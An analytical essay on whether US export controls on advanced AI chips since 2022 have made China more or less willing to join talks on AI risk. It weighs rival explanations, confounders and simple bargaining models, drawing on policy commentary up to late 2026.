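# Have US chip controls changed China's willingness to engage on AI risk? How to separate their effect from other causes

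## What is to be explained, and what would count as a cause

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips, which companies need in large numbers to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Over roughly the same period, governments have begun talks about the risks of AI, such as criminals using it for cyberattacks or to build weapons, AI failing inside critical infrastructure, and people losing control of it. China has joined some of these talks and stayed out of others. Analysts disagree about whether the chip restrictions made Beijing less willing to talk, made it more willing, or had little effect.

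### What the chip controls restrict

Chip controls are US export rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including remote access through data centres abroad, and to the equipment that makes them. Washington had already blocked sales to particular Chinese firms, such as the phone and chip company Huawei, but on 7 October 2022 it extended the controls to whole categories of goods. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, lists the exports that now needed a licence. They included high-performance chips, computers that contain them, goods bound for a Chinese supercomputer, and equipment for factories in China that make chips beyond set thresholds (for logic chips, roughly the 16- or 14-nanometre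 generation and anything finer). If the factory had Chinese owners, BIS would presume refusal. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the policy as a series of layers: the chips, the software and machines for making them, and the components for building those machines.

The official reasons were mostly about security and human rights. BIS said China used such chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and surveil its own citizens. The rules also had an openly competitive aim. At a briefing the following week, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), BIS tied them to a remark by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, about the need to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. This is an awkward starting point for diplomacy, because the US government wants to discuss the risks of AI with China while openly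 trying to keep China behind in it.

The rules have kept changing. Nvidia, the American company whose chips dominate AI, responded to the first round with the A800 and H800, versions for China in which it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS controlled those a year later, and Nvidia responded with another reduced chip, the H20. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration first required a licence for the H20 and then, within months, approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. This report calls a measure that reduces Chinese access to advanced chips a tightening, and one that restores some access a loosening. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains a further loosening in January 2026,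 for the more powerful H200, with a 25% charge. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a tightening in November 2026, a new licence requirement for chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

### What counts as engagement

Engagement means China's official participation in talks, declarations or channels on AI risk. Willingness is its readiness to engage, which nobody outside the Chinese leadership can observe directly. Outsiders can observe whether China attends, whom it sends, what its delegates discuss and what it agrees to.

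Attendance is the easiest of these to record but the least informative. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a dedicated dialogue on AI. The meeting was a success by attendance, but *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls it a mismatch. The Americans sent technical experts led by one White House official and one State Department official, while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation turned to politics and trade. The setting can matter too. The two governments held an AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

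China can accept anything from a shared statement to joint work. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goals in parallel, from collaboration, in which they work together, for example by testing a model. Most of what China has accepted so far looks like coordination. It signed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments at the first AI safety summit, in Britain, acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later it affirmed with the United States that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The summit results listed in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, include a channel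 for communicating about AI incidents, which would come closer to collaboration if the two governments use it.

Chip controls could have different effects on whether China attends talks, whom it sends and what is on the agenda, and what it signs. If a new rule angered Beijing, it might attend more meetings to press for the rule to be changed, but send trade negotiators instead of engineers and agree to less on AI itself. Anyone who counted only meetings would conclude that the rule had raised engagement. Beijing could also cancel a round of talks in protest and still stand by the nuclear statement, because it had its own reasons to keep machines away from the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the statement worked in roughly this way, since neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's.

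### Why a year without talks proves little

Talks take place only if both governments want them enough, so a year without talks may reflect American reluctance as easily as Chinese.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that in any given year there is a 60% chance that China is willing to talk and, independently, a 50% chance that the United States is, and that talks happen whenever both are willing. Talks then happen in 30% of years. A year without talks raises the probability that China was unwilling from 40% to about 57% (0.4 divided by 0.7), which makes it weak evidence. If the United States were instead 95% likely to be willing, a year without talks would raise that probability to about 93%. The absence of talks is therefore much stronger evidence of Chinese unwillingness when Washington was likely to be willing.

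Washington has often been reluctant to engage. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) observes that the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety" altogether, and cites Vice President JD Vance's line that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. It also finds that a limited willingness to deal with China has lasted across administrations. Sometimes China has been absent because others left it out. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that research AI risks and test advanced models, started work in November 2024 without China among its members, and it would be a mistake to count that as a Chinese refusal.

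The same problem affects what China accepts, since China can accept only what is offered. At the September 2026 summit, Trump agreed to the incident channel. He also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the summit produced little on AI, that was at least partly because of Trump.

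A meeting that does happen is better evidence, because it shows that both governments were willing enough to attend. But when talks take place after a year without them, either government may have become more willing. MacCarthy and Schonander date the push to restart talks in 2026 from 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. The announcement could have changed minds in Washington, Beijing, or both. Invitations, refusals and stated conditions are more useful than a calendar of meetings, because they can show which government held back.

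### Counterfactuals, confounders and mediators

A claim that the controls caused a change compares what China did with what it would have done if the controls had been absent or different and everything else had been the same. Nobody can observe this alternative, which is called the counterfactual. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) makes such a comparison for a different outcome, chip production. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would have received its first machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest chip features, in 2019. The Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. The article argues that if the machine had arrived, SMIC would probably have bought many more and would now be second only to Taiwan's TSMC in advanced chips. These later steps are more open to dispute than the first, which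 is based on an actual sale.

AI diplomacy offers few such cases, and almost no record from before the controls. As Bucknall and colleagues note, AI became a topic for a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents only in 2023, and the first AI safety summit met in November of that year, when the controls were already a year old. Nearly all of China's record on AI risk therefore comes from the period of controls. A simple comparison with the years before October 2022 would wrongly credit the controls with raising engagement from about zero, because AI itself changed so much in the meantime. Claims that the controls reduced engagement often rest on no comparison at all. Bucknall and colleagues write in a footnote that export controls have affected US-Chinese cooperation on AI. That may be true, but there they cite only the purpose of the controls and don't try to work out what cooperation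 would have looked like without them.

A confounder affects both the controls and Chinese engagement, which can make them look causally linked. Trade fights are the obvious candidate. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 while it was raising tariffs on China, and three months later it reversed itself. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes export controls as moving in step with tariff brinkmanship. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. If AI talks also slow during trade fights and pick up during truces, they will correlate with the chip rules even if Beijing never connects the two.

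Progress in AI is another confounder, and it biases the comparison in the opposite direction. According to AI Frontiers, American officials had been tracking evidence that AI systems improve with more computing power, and this helped direct the October 2022 controls at AI. The same progress could give Beijing its own reasons to discuss the risks. Stricter controls and more talks would then coincide, and the controls would seem to have encouraged the talks.

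A mediator is a step through which a cause works. For example, a new chip rule might lead Beijing to retaliate, the retaliation might worsen overall relations, and worse relations might end AI talks. Beijing has already retaliated. The Congressional Research Service describes Chinese export controls on gallium, germanium and rare-earth magnets, along with antitrust actions, as ways to pressure the United States and retaliate over its controls.

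The difficulty is that the general state of US-China relations is both a confounder and a mediator. Bad relations make Washington likelier to issue a rule and Beijing likelier to skip a meeting. The rule, once issued, makes relations worse. In a diagram, where each arrow means "affects":

```
relations before  →  chip rule
relations before  →  relations after  →  AI talks
chip rule         →  relations after  →  AI talks
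chip rule         →  AI talks
```

To estimate the rule's full effect, researchers should compare cases in which relations were alike *before* the rule. Holding relations constant *after* the rule removes the part of the effect that comes through changed relations, which may be most of it. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of talks by 25 percentage points, 20 by worsening relations and 5 directly. A study that holds later relations constant will find only the 5.

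The same goes for arguments in ordinary prose. The argument that the bad relationship ended the talks, not the chips, only rebuts the view that controls matter if the relationship would have been just as bad without the controls.

In practice, "before" and "after" are hard to separate. BIS takes time to develop a rule, and the Congressional Research Service points out that firms may anticipate it. Beijing presumably may too, so relations can sour before the rule is issued. Rules also come in series. Relations in the summer of 2023 were partly a result of the October 2022 rule and may have been partly a cause of the October 2023 rule. They are therefore a mediator for the first rule and possibly a confounder for the second, and no single adjustment handles both.

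### One new rule and the whole policy

"The effect of the controls" can mean the effect of adding one more rule to those already in force, or the effect of the whole policy compared with a history in which the United States never began it in 2022. Morrison Foerster describes the policy as far from linear, but with a clear long-term trend towards wider controls. By the fourth year, Beijing had little left to learn from another rule about what Washington was trying to do, so a new rule might have no visible effect on talks even if the policy as a whole had changed China's attitude a great deal.

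For example, the rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, the same day that Trump and Xi held a meeting that *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes as warm. This counts against the idea that any tightening makes Beijing walk away at once, but it doesn't show what the two governments would be discussing if there had been no controls for four years. Evidence from loosening the controls is limited in the same way. Permission to buy the H200 left the restrictions on chipmaking equipment in place, so a disappointing response to it would not show how Beijing would respond to a real end to the policy.

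Even one rule can be hard to classify as a tightening or a loosening. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 scheme for licensing AI chips worldwide that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the measure in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as a way to stop evasion of existing restrictions, though Beijing may not see it that way. Similarly, on 13 May 2025 BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would break US export rules. Whether to count that day as a loosening or a tightening is a judgement call, and a study that counts both has to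 make many such calls.

### The main dates

October 2022 is the usual starting point, but Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), from a Chinese business publication, begins two months earlier, with limits on chip-design software. (Sources also differ on the H20: the Congressional Research Service dates the curb to May 2025 in one table, but the Nvidia filing it cites is from April.)

| Date | Chip measures | AI engagement | Other shocks |
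|---|---|---|---|
| Aug. 2022 | Limits on software for designing the most advanced chips | | US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan |
| Oct. 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment | | |
| Oct. 2023 | Controls extended to the A800 and H800 | | |
| Nov. 2023 | | China signs Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi discuss AI | Biden–Xi summit in California |
| May 2024 | | Geneva talks; China stays out of governments' statement at Seoul AI summit | |
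| Nov. 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear weapons use | Trump wins US election |
| Dec. 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 entities blacklisted | | |
| Jan.–Feb. 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule (Jan.) | China signs Paris AI summit statement, US does not (Feb.) | Trump takes office (Jan.) |
| Apr. 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | | Steep rise in US and Chinese tariffs |
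| July–Aug. 2025 | US agrees to H20 sales, then licenses them | China proposes a world AI cooperation organisation (July) | US–China tariff talks |
| Oct. 2025 | | | China widens rare-earth export controls |
| Jan.–Feb. 2026 | Case-by-case licensing for the H200 (Jan.) | | US Supreme Court rules against emergency-powers tariffs (Feb.) |
| Apr. 2026 | | | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree to an AI dialogue | Trump–Xi summit in Beijing |
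| Sept. 2026 | | AI dialogue within trade talks; agreement on incident channel | Xi's state visit to Washington; tariff cuts |
| Nov. 2026 | Remote-access rule in force (19 Nov.) | | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen (19 Nov.) |

### Four rival explanations

1. Chip controls make China less willing to engage, because they sour relations and suggest to Beijing that talk of AI safety is one more way to hold it back.
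2. Chip controls make China more willing to engage, because a country that is short of computing power has more to gain from restraint on all sides, or from a table at which it can bargain over chips.
3. Taiwan, tariffs and summits decide, and AI talks start and stop with the relationship as a whole, so that the chip controls add little of their own.
4. China's own priorities and fears about AI decide, and Beijing engages when its leaders see a danger or an advantage in the technology, whatever the United States does about chips.

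## The view that chip controls make China less willing to talk

In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a policy memo that called for tighter chip controls and argued that a large lead over China would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA Group, thinks tighter controls would hinder that engagement. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes his objection that Anthropic hadn't explained how deeper engagement on safety could survive the diplomatic consequences of tighter controls. A strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and "illicit extraction", he wrote, "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

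That remark is as much about how Americans justify the controls as about the controls themselves. Washington could in principle keep the same rules and drop the rhetoric, but the two have gone together from the start. In the autumn of 2022, when the first rules came out, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, was calling for as large a lead as possible. It is therefore hard to tell whether Beijing is reacting to the rules or to the rhetoric.

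The Biden administration described its policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the restrictions grew to cover whole supply chains. China's AI plans are mostly about spreading AI through its economy, so such broad controls look to Beijing like an attempt to slow Chinese growth. Triolo thinks narrower controls could make Beijing more willing to join dialogues on AI governance, because they would weaken the impression that security is a "pretext". This is a forecast, and he gives no example of narrower controls having that effect.

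Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the controls in January 2023 but has since come to a similar position. In 2026 he spent eight days in China promoting a book and had about 30 conversations about AI, in which people kept raising safety unprompted. Friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect indifference. In an interview with The Wire China he called the controls "an act of aggression" that can't be constructive for dialogue. He wouldn't give them up unilaterally, but he would consider loosening them as a "sweetener" for an agreement to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. He thinks the United States would lose little by this, because he estimates that the controls have left China only six months behind.

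Mallaby's claim about willingness is more modest than the word "aggression" suggests. Asked whether China would refuse to talk unless the controls were lifted, he said the two governments could try to start talks with them in place. His trip also gives the view limited support. The people he met were interested in AI safety despite more than three years of controls. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate. If that is true, China has a reason to be reluctant to talk that is unrelated to chips.

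Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, writes in a note to *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, that intensified chip controls "will undermine cooperation", especially if governments come to use features built into chips to verify AI agreements. He concedes that this loss of cooperation might be worth accepting. The point about verification is partly separate from willingness, since China could want an agreement as much as ever but have fewer American chips that could be used to verify it.

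People who hold this view mostly agree that the controls do damage, but they are less clear about how. The damage could happen in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

### Suspicion that safety is a pretext

If Chinese officials believe that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back, they will discount American proposals, including good ones. Chip controls make this belief more plausible, because the government proposing limits on AI is already limiting China's. Even a freeze that applied equally to both countries would lock in any American lead that the controls had helped to produce. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, though he concludes that Washington should be ready to threaten more restrictions. MacCarthy and Schonander warn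 of the same reaction on open-source models, which anyone can download and most Chinese companies favour. They argue that if Americans used safety talks to press China to restrict these models, Beijing would see a backdoor attempt to make it less competitive.

*Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre, offers a Chinese academic version of the containment argument. They think a binary logic still dominates the debate in Washington, in which the United States must stay dominant and China must not catch up. They see this logic even in the loosening of early 2026, when, in their account, Washington approved sales of the H200 because it wanted to keep the Chinese market without giving China a stable source of advanced computing power. They also say that requiring the chips to pass through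 the United States for testing has heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. If they are right, loosening on American terms may do little to reduce suspicion.

Some Chinese distrust of safety talk has sources other than the chip controls. Another commentary from Fudan University treats the catastrophic risks described by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly as a way to build market confidence before the company sold shares to the public. A third, also from Fudan, places Anthropic's proposal for a conditional pause in AI development within a "safety narrative" that the company began building early. A reader in Beijing who attributed Anthropic's warnings to commercial motives would have no reason to change their mind if the chip controls were lifted.

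If chip controls have made China suspicious of the US, it would still attend talks on AI risk but share little technical detail. Attending would let it learn what the US is thinking and avoid blame for staying away. It would send diplomats, keep to general principles and say little about how Chinese companies test their models. It would also be more open with governments that don't restrict its access to chips.

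China sent diplomats and political officials to the Geneva meeting of May 2024, which fits this prediction, but the way its government is organised could also explain the choice. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that neither the US nor China has a government body with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. In China, responsibility is spread across ministries, security agencies and expert networks, so the government might well send its foreign ministry to a meeting about AI whether or not it was suspicious. The *Roadmap* also describes technical expertise as sorely lacking in Geneva generally, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander say the Americans brought technical experts. If both delegations were short of expertise, the thin discussion is much weaker evidence of Chinese suspicion.

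### Retaliation by withholding talks

Beijing could also respond to a new chip rule by cancelling or postponing the next AI meeting. This is the easiest of the four mechanisms to test, because the cancellation or postponement should come soon after the rule, probably with a public statement that names it.

But the test works only if there is a meeting to cancel and Washington wants it, because withholding something the other side doesn't value is no punishment. Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden administration official, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Trump administration at first didn't want a dialogue on AI safety. Beijing therefore had little to gain by refusing one for much of 2025, so the absence of dramatic cancellations that year is weak evidence against retaliation.

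The second round of the Geneva dialogue never took place, which makes it the obvious candidate for a meeting lost to retaliation over chip controls. The Fudan University researchers date the standstill to the start of Trump's second term. They don't blame the AI Diffusion Rule, though it came out in the same month and would have supported their argument about containment.

Beijing also has much stronger ways to put pressure on Washington than refusing to discuss AI risk. Triolo describes the licensing system for rare earths and magnets that Beijing introduced in April 2025, and argues that it will constrain American action against China for a decade. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that in October 2026 China proposed new export curbs of its own while the two governments were making progress on AI safety talks and on a channel for reporting incidents.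 Whatever the motive for those curbs, Beijing was evidently able to restrict technology while continuing to talk.

Retaliation may still have a small effect. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But Xiao presents this as a way to protect the minimum confidence that officials need for technical work, which is closer to the argument from suspicion than to a threat of retaliation.

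### Linkage to chip concessions

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. In this case, Beijing would hold back on AI safety until Washington gave it better access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, says the foreign policy experts whom China sent to Geneva were motivated to get export controls lifted. It advises the US to reject any "chips for safety" deal, as Washington did in 2024. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI dialogue, which connects the two issues without making chip access a condition for talks. They also write that China appears willing to discuss AI safety.

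If China is using linkage, holding back from AI risk talks to get chips, it should state its conditions explicitly and become more willing to talk when controls ease. Suspicion differs because a government that distrusts the US may respond to an offer of chips by suspecting a problem with them.

It is tempting to read Chinese conditions as proof that the controls have made Beijing less willing to engage. They aren't, as a simple bargaining example shows. Let *v* be the value to Beijing of a joint arrangement for testing AI models and *c* the value of a chip concession. Beijing can accept the arrangement now and get *v*. Or it can hold out, with a probability *p* of getting both and otherwise getting neither. Holding out pays when *p*(*v* + *c*) is greater than *v*, which is the same as

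*p* > *v* / (*v* + *c*)

If *v* is 2 and *c* is 6, Beijing should hold out whenever it sees more than a 25% chance of success. Without chip controls, *c* would be zero because there would be no concession to win, and Beijing would accept at once. So the controls delay an agreement in this example, even though Beijing wants the arrangement just as much in both cases. They also give it a strong reason to attend every meeting, because it can't ask for chips if it isn't there. Linkage can therefore lead China to attend more meetings while accepting less.

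The same inequality implies that linkage should fade as *c* falls. If *c* drops from 6 to 2, Beijing needs better than even odds for holding out to be worthwhile. There are signs that American chips are worth less to Beijing than they were. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that the Chinese authorities would rather accept a temporary gap in capability than depend permanently on a supplier Washington can cut off. The Fudan researchers report that Chinese-made chips accounted for more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) adds that developers increasingly get around hardware limits with more efficient algorithms. These changes do little to reduce the value of chipmaking equipment, and Beijing might demand an end to the controls on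 principle even if it never bought another Nvidia chip.

Meanwhile, *p* has probably risen. The Biden administration refused to trade chips for safety, but the Trump administration has sold access to the H20 and H200 for a share of the proceeds. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described US technology controls as falling between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement. A Chinese negotiator who read that would have some reason to wait. This is also a problem for Mallaby's proposal, because an American offer to loosen controls could lead Beijing to treat its participation in safety talks as something to trade for concessions.

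### Weaker advocates inside China

The slowest mechanism works through Chinese politics. Some Chinese scientists and officials want to cooperate with the United States on AI risk, but they have to persuade colleagues who don't. Triolo argues that controls that seem designed to slow China's economy strengthen "the hardliners" who call for decoupling. An official who argued for sharing test results with the Americans would be in a weak position the week a new chip rule came out.

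If this mechanism is at work, its effects should appear gradually over some years: fewer safety specialists in Chinese delegations, less influence for them at home, and more caution about contact with Americans. The damage would also outlast the rule that caused it, because someone who had lost an argument inside a ministry would not win it back just because Washington approved a chip sale.

So far the advocates don't seem to have lost ground overall. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis, the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese experts and institutions, elevated people who appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, and a speech by Xi shows signs of their influence. But according to the same analysis, the network is likely to have trouble working with the United States, partly because of uncertainty about the American government's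 own AI testing centre, the Trump administration's emphasis on opportunity over safety, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. Chip controls could plausibly have contributed to the hawkish attitudes, but hardly to the rest.

Unofficial contact has also continued, with a dozen discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023, according to a column in Jewish World Review. But Xiao says Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet directly, and she wants them to be able to take part without fearing for their future travel or academic exchanges. Those fears are more about visas and reputations than chips. Still, the advocates might have gained more influence without the controls.

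### Attendance and substance

The main objection to this view is that China kept attending AI meetings while the controls grew. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing initially gave the Biden administration "the cold shoulder" on AI safety, then gradually came to see no major downside to discussing it. That change came after the first broad controls and is the opposite of what we would expect if they had driven China away. The two governments then held an AI dialogue in September 2026, with most of the controls still in force. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported the meeting while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Two months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned, MacCarthy thought Washington would almost certainly tighten the controls but that this was unlikely to end the AI safety dialogue.

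Defenders of the view can reply that Beijing attends talks because attending requires little of it, and that the controls have removed its interest in doing anything difficult there. This reply has some support, since the Carnegie Endowment says the Geneva meeting failed to deliver meaningful progress.

There were no official talks before the controls, so nobody can show that the controls caused a "loss" by making a richer discussion poorer. The reply could also make the view impossible to refute, because its defenders could blame the controls if China stayed away and call the talks hollow if it came. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what would count as substantive talks. Xiao's proposals would be a reasonable standard. She suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly, shared methods for evaluating models, and designated contact points for AI emergencies. If China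 agreed to these and used them while the controls stayed tight, the reply would fail.

Xiao also shows that someone can object to export controls and still be eager for talks. She lists the controls among the contradictions in American policy, and in the same article calls sustained dialogue "a strategic necessity". She also criticizes her own side. She writes that Beijing has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement but has yet to publish a clear agenda for it, which has left the Americans to shape much of what the two governments discuss. Suspicion of American motives could explain the missing agenda, but so could the lack of anyone in Beijing with both the expertise and the authority to write one.

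## The view that chip controls make China more willing to talk

Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls and led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, wants tighter controls partly because he wants an agreement with China on AI safety. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, he advised Washington in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* to open a narrow dialogue on safety while applying "maximum pressure" through export controls. He expects this pressure to make Beijing more willing to talk eventually, whereas Triolo expects it to put Beijing off.

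### How a wider lead is supposed to work

McGuire thinks China's leaders worry more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists getting hold of a dangerous model. He puts the American lead at eight months and says Beijing believes it can close that gap, so it has little reason to accept limits that would stop it from catching up. If it did sign an agreement to limits, it would probably break them, because it doesn't fear American reprisals.

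McGuire argues that a wide and fast-growing American lead would change this. If Chinese leaders came to see American AI as a profound threat to their security, they would welcome negotiations that put even modest limits on it. They would have little leverage, but they would be more likely to keep their side of a deal because superior American models would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate.

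He wants to use chip controls to widen the US lead. He estimates that in 2026 China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms, so its companies still depend on American chips that they buy, smuggle or rent abroad. He thinks the lead could grow from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four if Washington closed those routes.

The core of the argument fits in one inequality. Let *q* be the chance Beijing gives itself of catching up, *G* what catching up would be worth to it, and *h* the harm from unrestrained American AI that an agreement would prevent. If the agreement would freeze the gap, Beijing gains by signing only when

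*h* > *qG*

McGuire claims that a wider lead raises *h* and lowers *q*. Suppose that *q* is 0.4, *G* is 10 and *h* is 2. Beijing refuses, because *h* is less than *qG*, which is 4. If a wider lead cuts *q* to 0.2 and raises *h* to 4, Beijing accepts, because *qG* is now only 2. But *G* may rise as well, since catching up is worth more when being behind is more dangerous. If *G* rises from 10 to 25, *qG* becomes 5 and Beijing refuses again. McGuire doesn't discuss this possibility, though his conclusion depends on *G* not rising too much.

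### Who else makes the argument, and what they stand to gain

On 14 May 2026, during the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. He added that the lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, according to Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Domino Theory quotes him doubting that the two countries would be "having the same discussions if they were this far ahead of us". Bessent was comparing an American lead with a Chinese one. McGuire's theory is about the difference between a lead of eight months and one of two years, so it could be wrong even if Bessent is right. Bessent also had an obvious reason to credit American strength for talks his own government was arranging.

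Anthropic published its policy memo the same day, while Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes the prospects for productive engagement as "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". The company wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and expects it to give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. But part of its case concerns how Americans would behave. If the race were close, it argues, companies in both countries would rush to release models and both governments would hesitate to regulate. A lead would ease that pressure on the American side, which could justify controls even if they did not make China more willing to talk.

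The lead over China has a similar role in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. The last of his plan's three steps is coordination with authoritarian governments. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the passage on China as saying that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. Amodei therefore asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), again paired "holding the line on export controls" with coordination with China.

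Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so it stands to gain from rules that slow them down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. McGuire is defending a policy he worked on in government. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason not to treat agreement among these people as independent confirmation.

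Beijing responded to Amodei's essay two days after it came out. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) treat the reply as a rejection of slowing down, though probably not a permanent one.

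Guo's hostile reply to a proposal that combined controls with cooperation looks bad for McGuire's side, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. Guo was replying to a company executive, not to an offer from the US government, and he also said that all parties should work together on AI. Later that month Xi visited Washington and the two governments agreed on the incident channel. The reply is decent evidence of how Beijing wants to sound when it discusses such proposals in public.

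### Does a lead make China willing?

McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on US-Russia arms control policy in the first Trump administration, takes his main evidence from the Cold War. He writes that nuclear negotiations produced nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests and an agreement to set up a hotline. He argues that China's leaders lack the sense of responsibility that the crisis gave the Americans and the Soviets, because China has never been through one like it.

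This history is much better evidence that a shock brings rivals to an agreement than that a lead does. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the years before 1962, when by McGuire's own account the talks made no progress. Its lead was even greater in 1946, when it was the only country with the bomb, and the Soviet Union rejected its Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. The first limits on the two countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up. AI could turn out differently. But McGuire rejects waiting for an AI version of the missile crisis as a gamble on disaster, and his example offers little support for the route to agreement he recommends instead.

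He also reports that leading Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and think the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. He cites this to show how reluctant China is. If he is right, a wider US lead could also deepen the suspicion that Washington wants limits in order to keep China behind.

Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein try to avoid this problem by threatening restrictions to reach a mutual deal. Beijing would then gain something by agreeing, because Washington wouldn't carry out the threat. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the dialogue altogether, so China couldn't win relief from them by accepting limits on its AI. His version relies almost entirely on fear of American AI to persuade Beijing.

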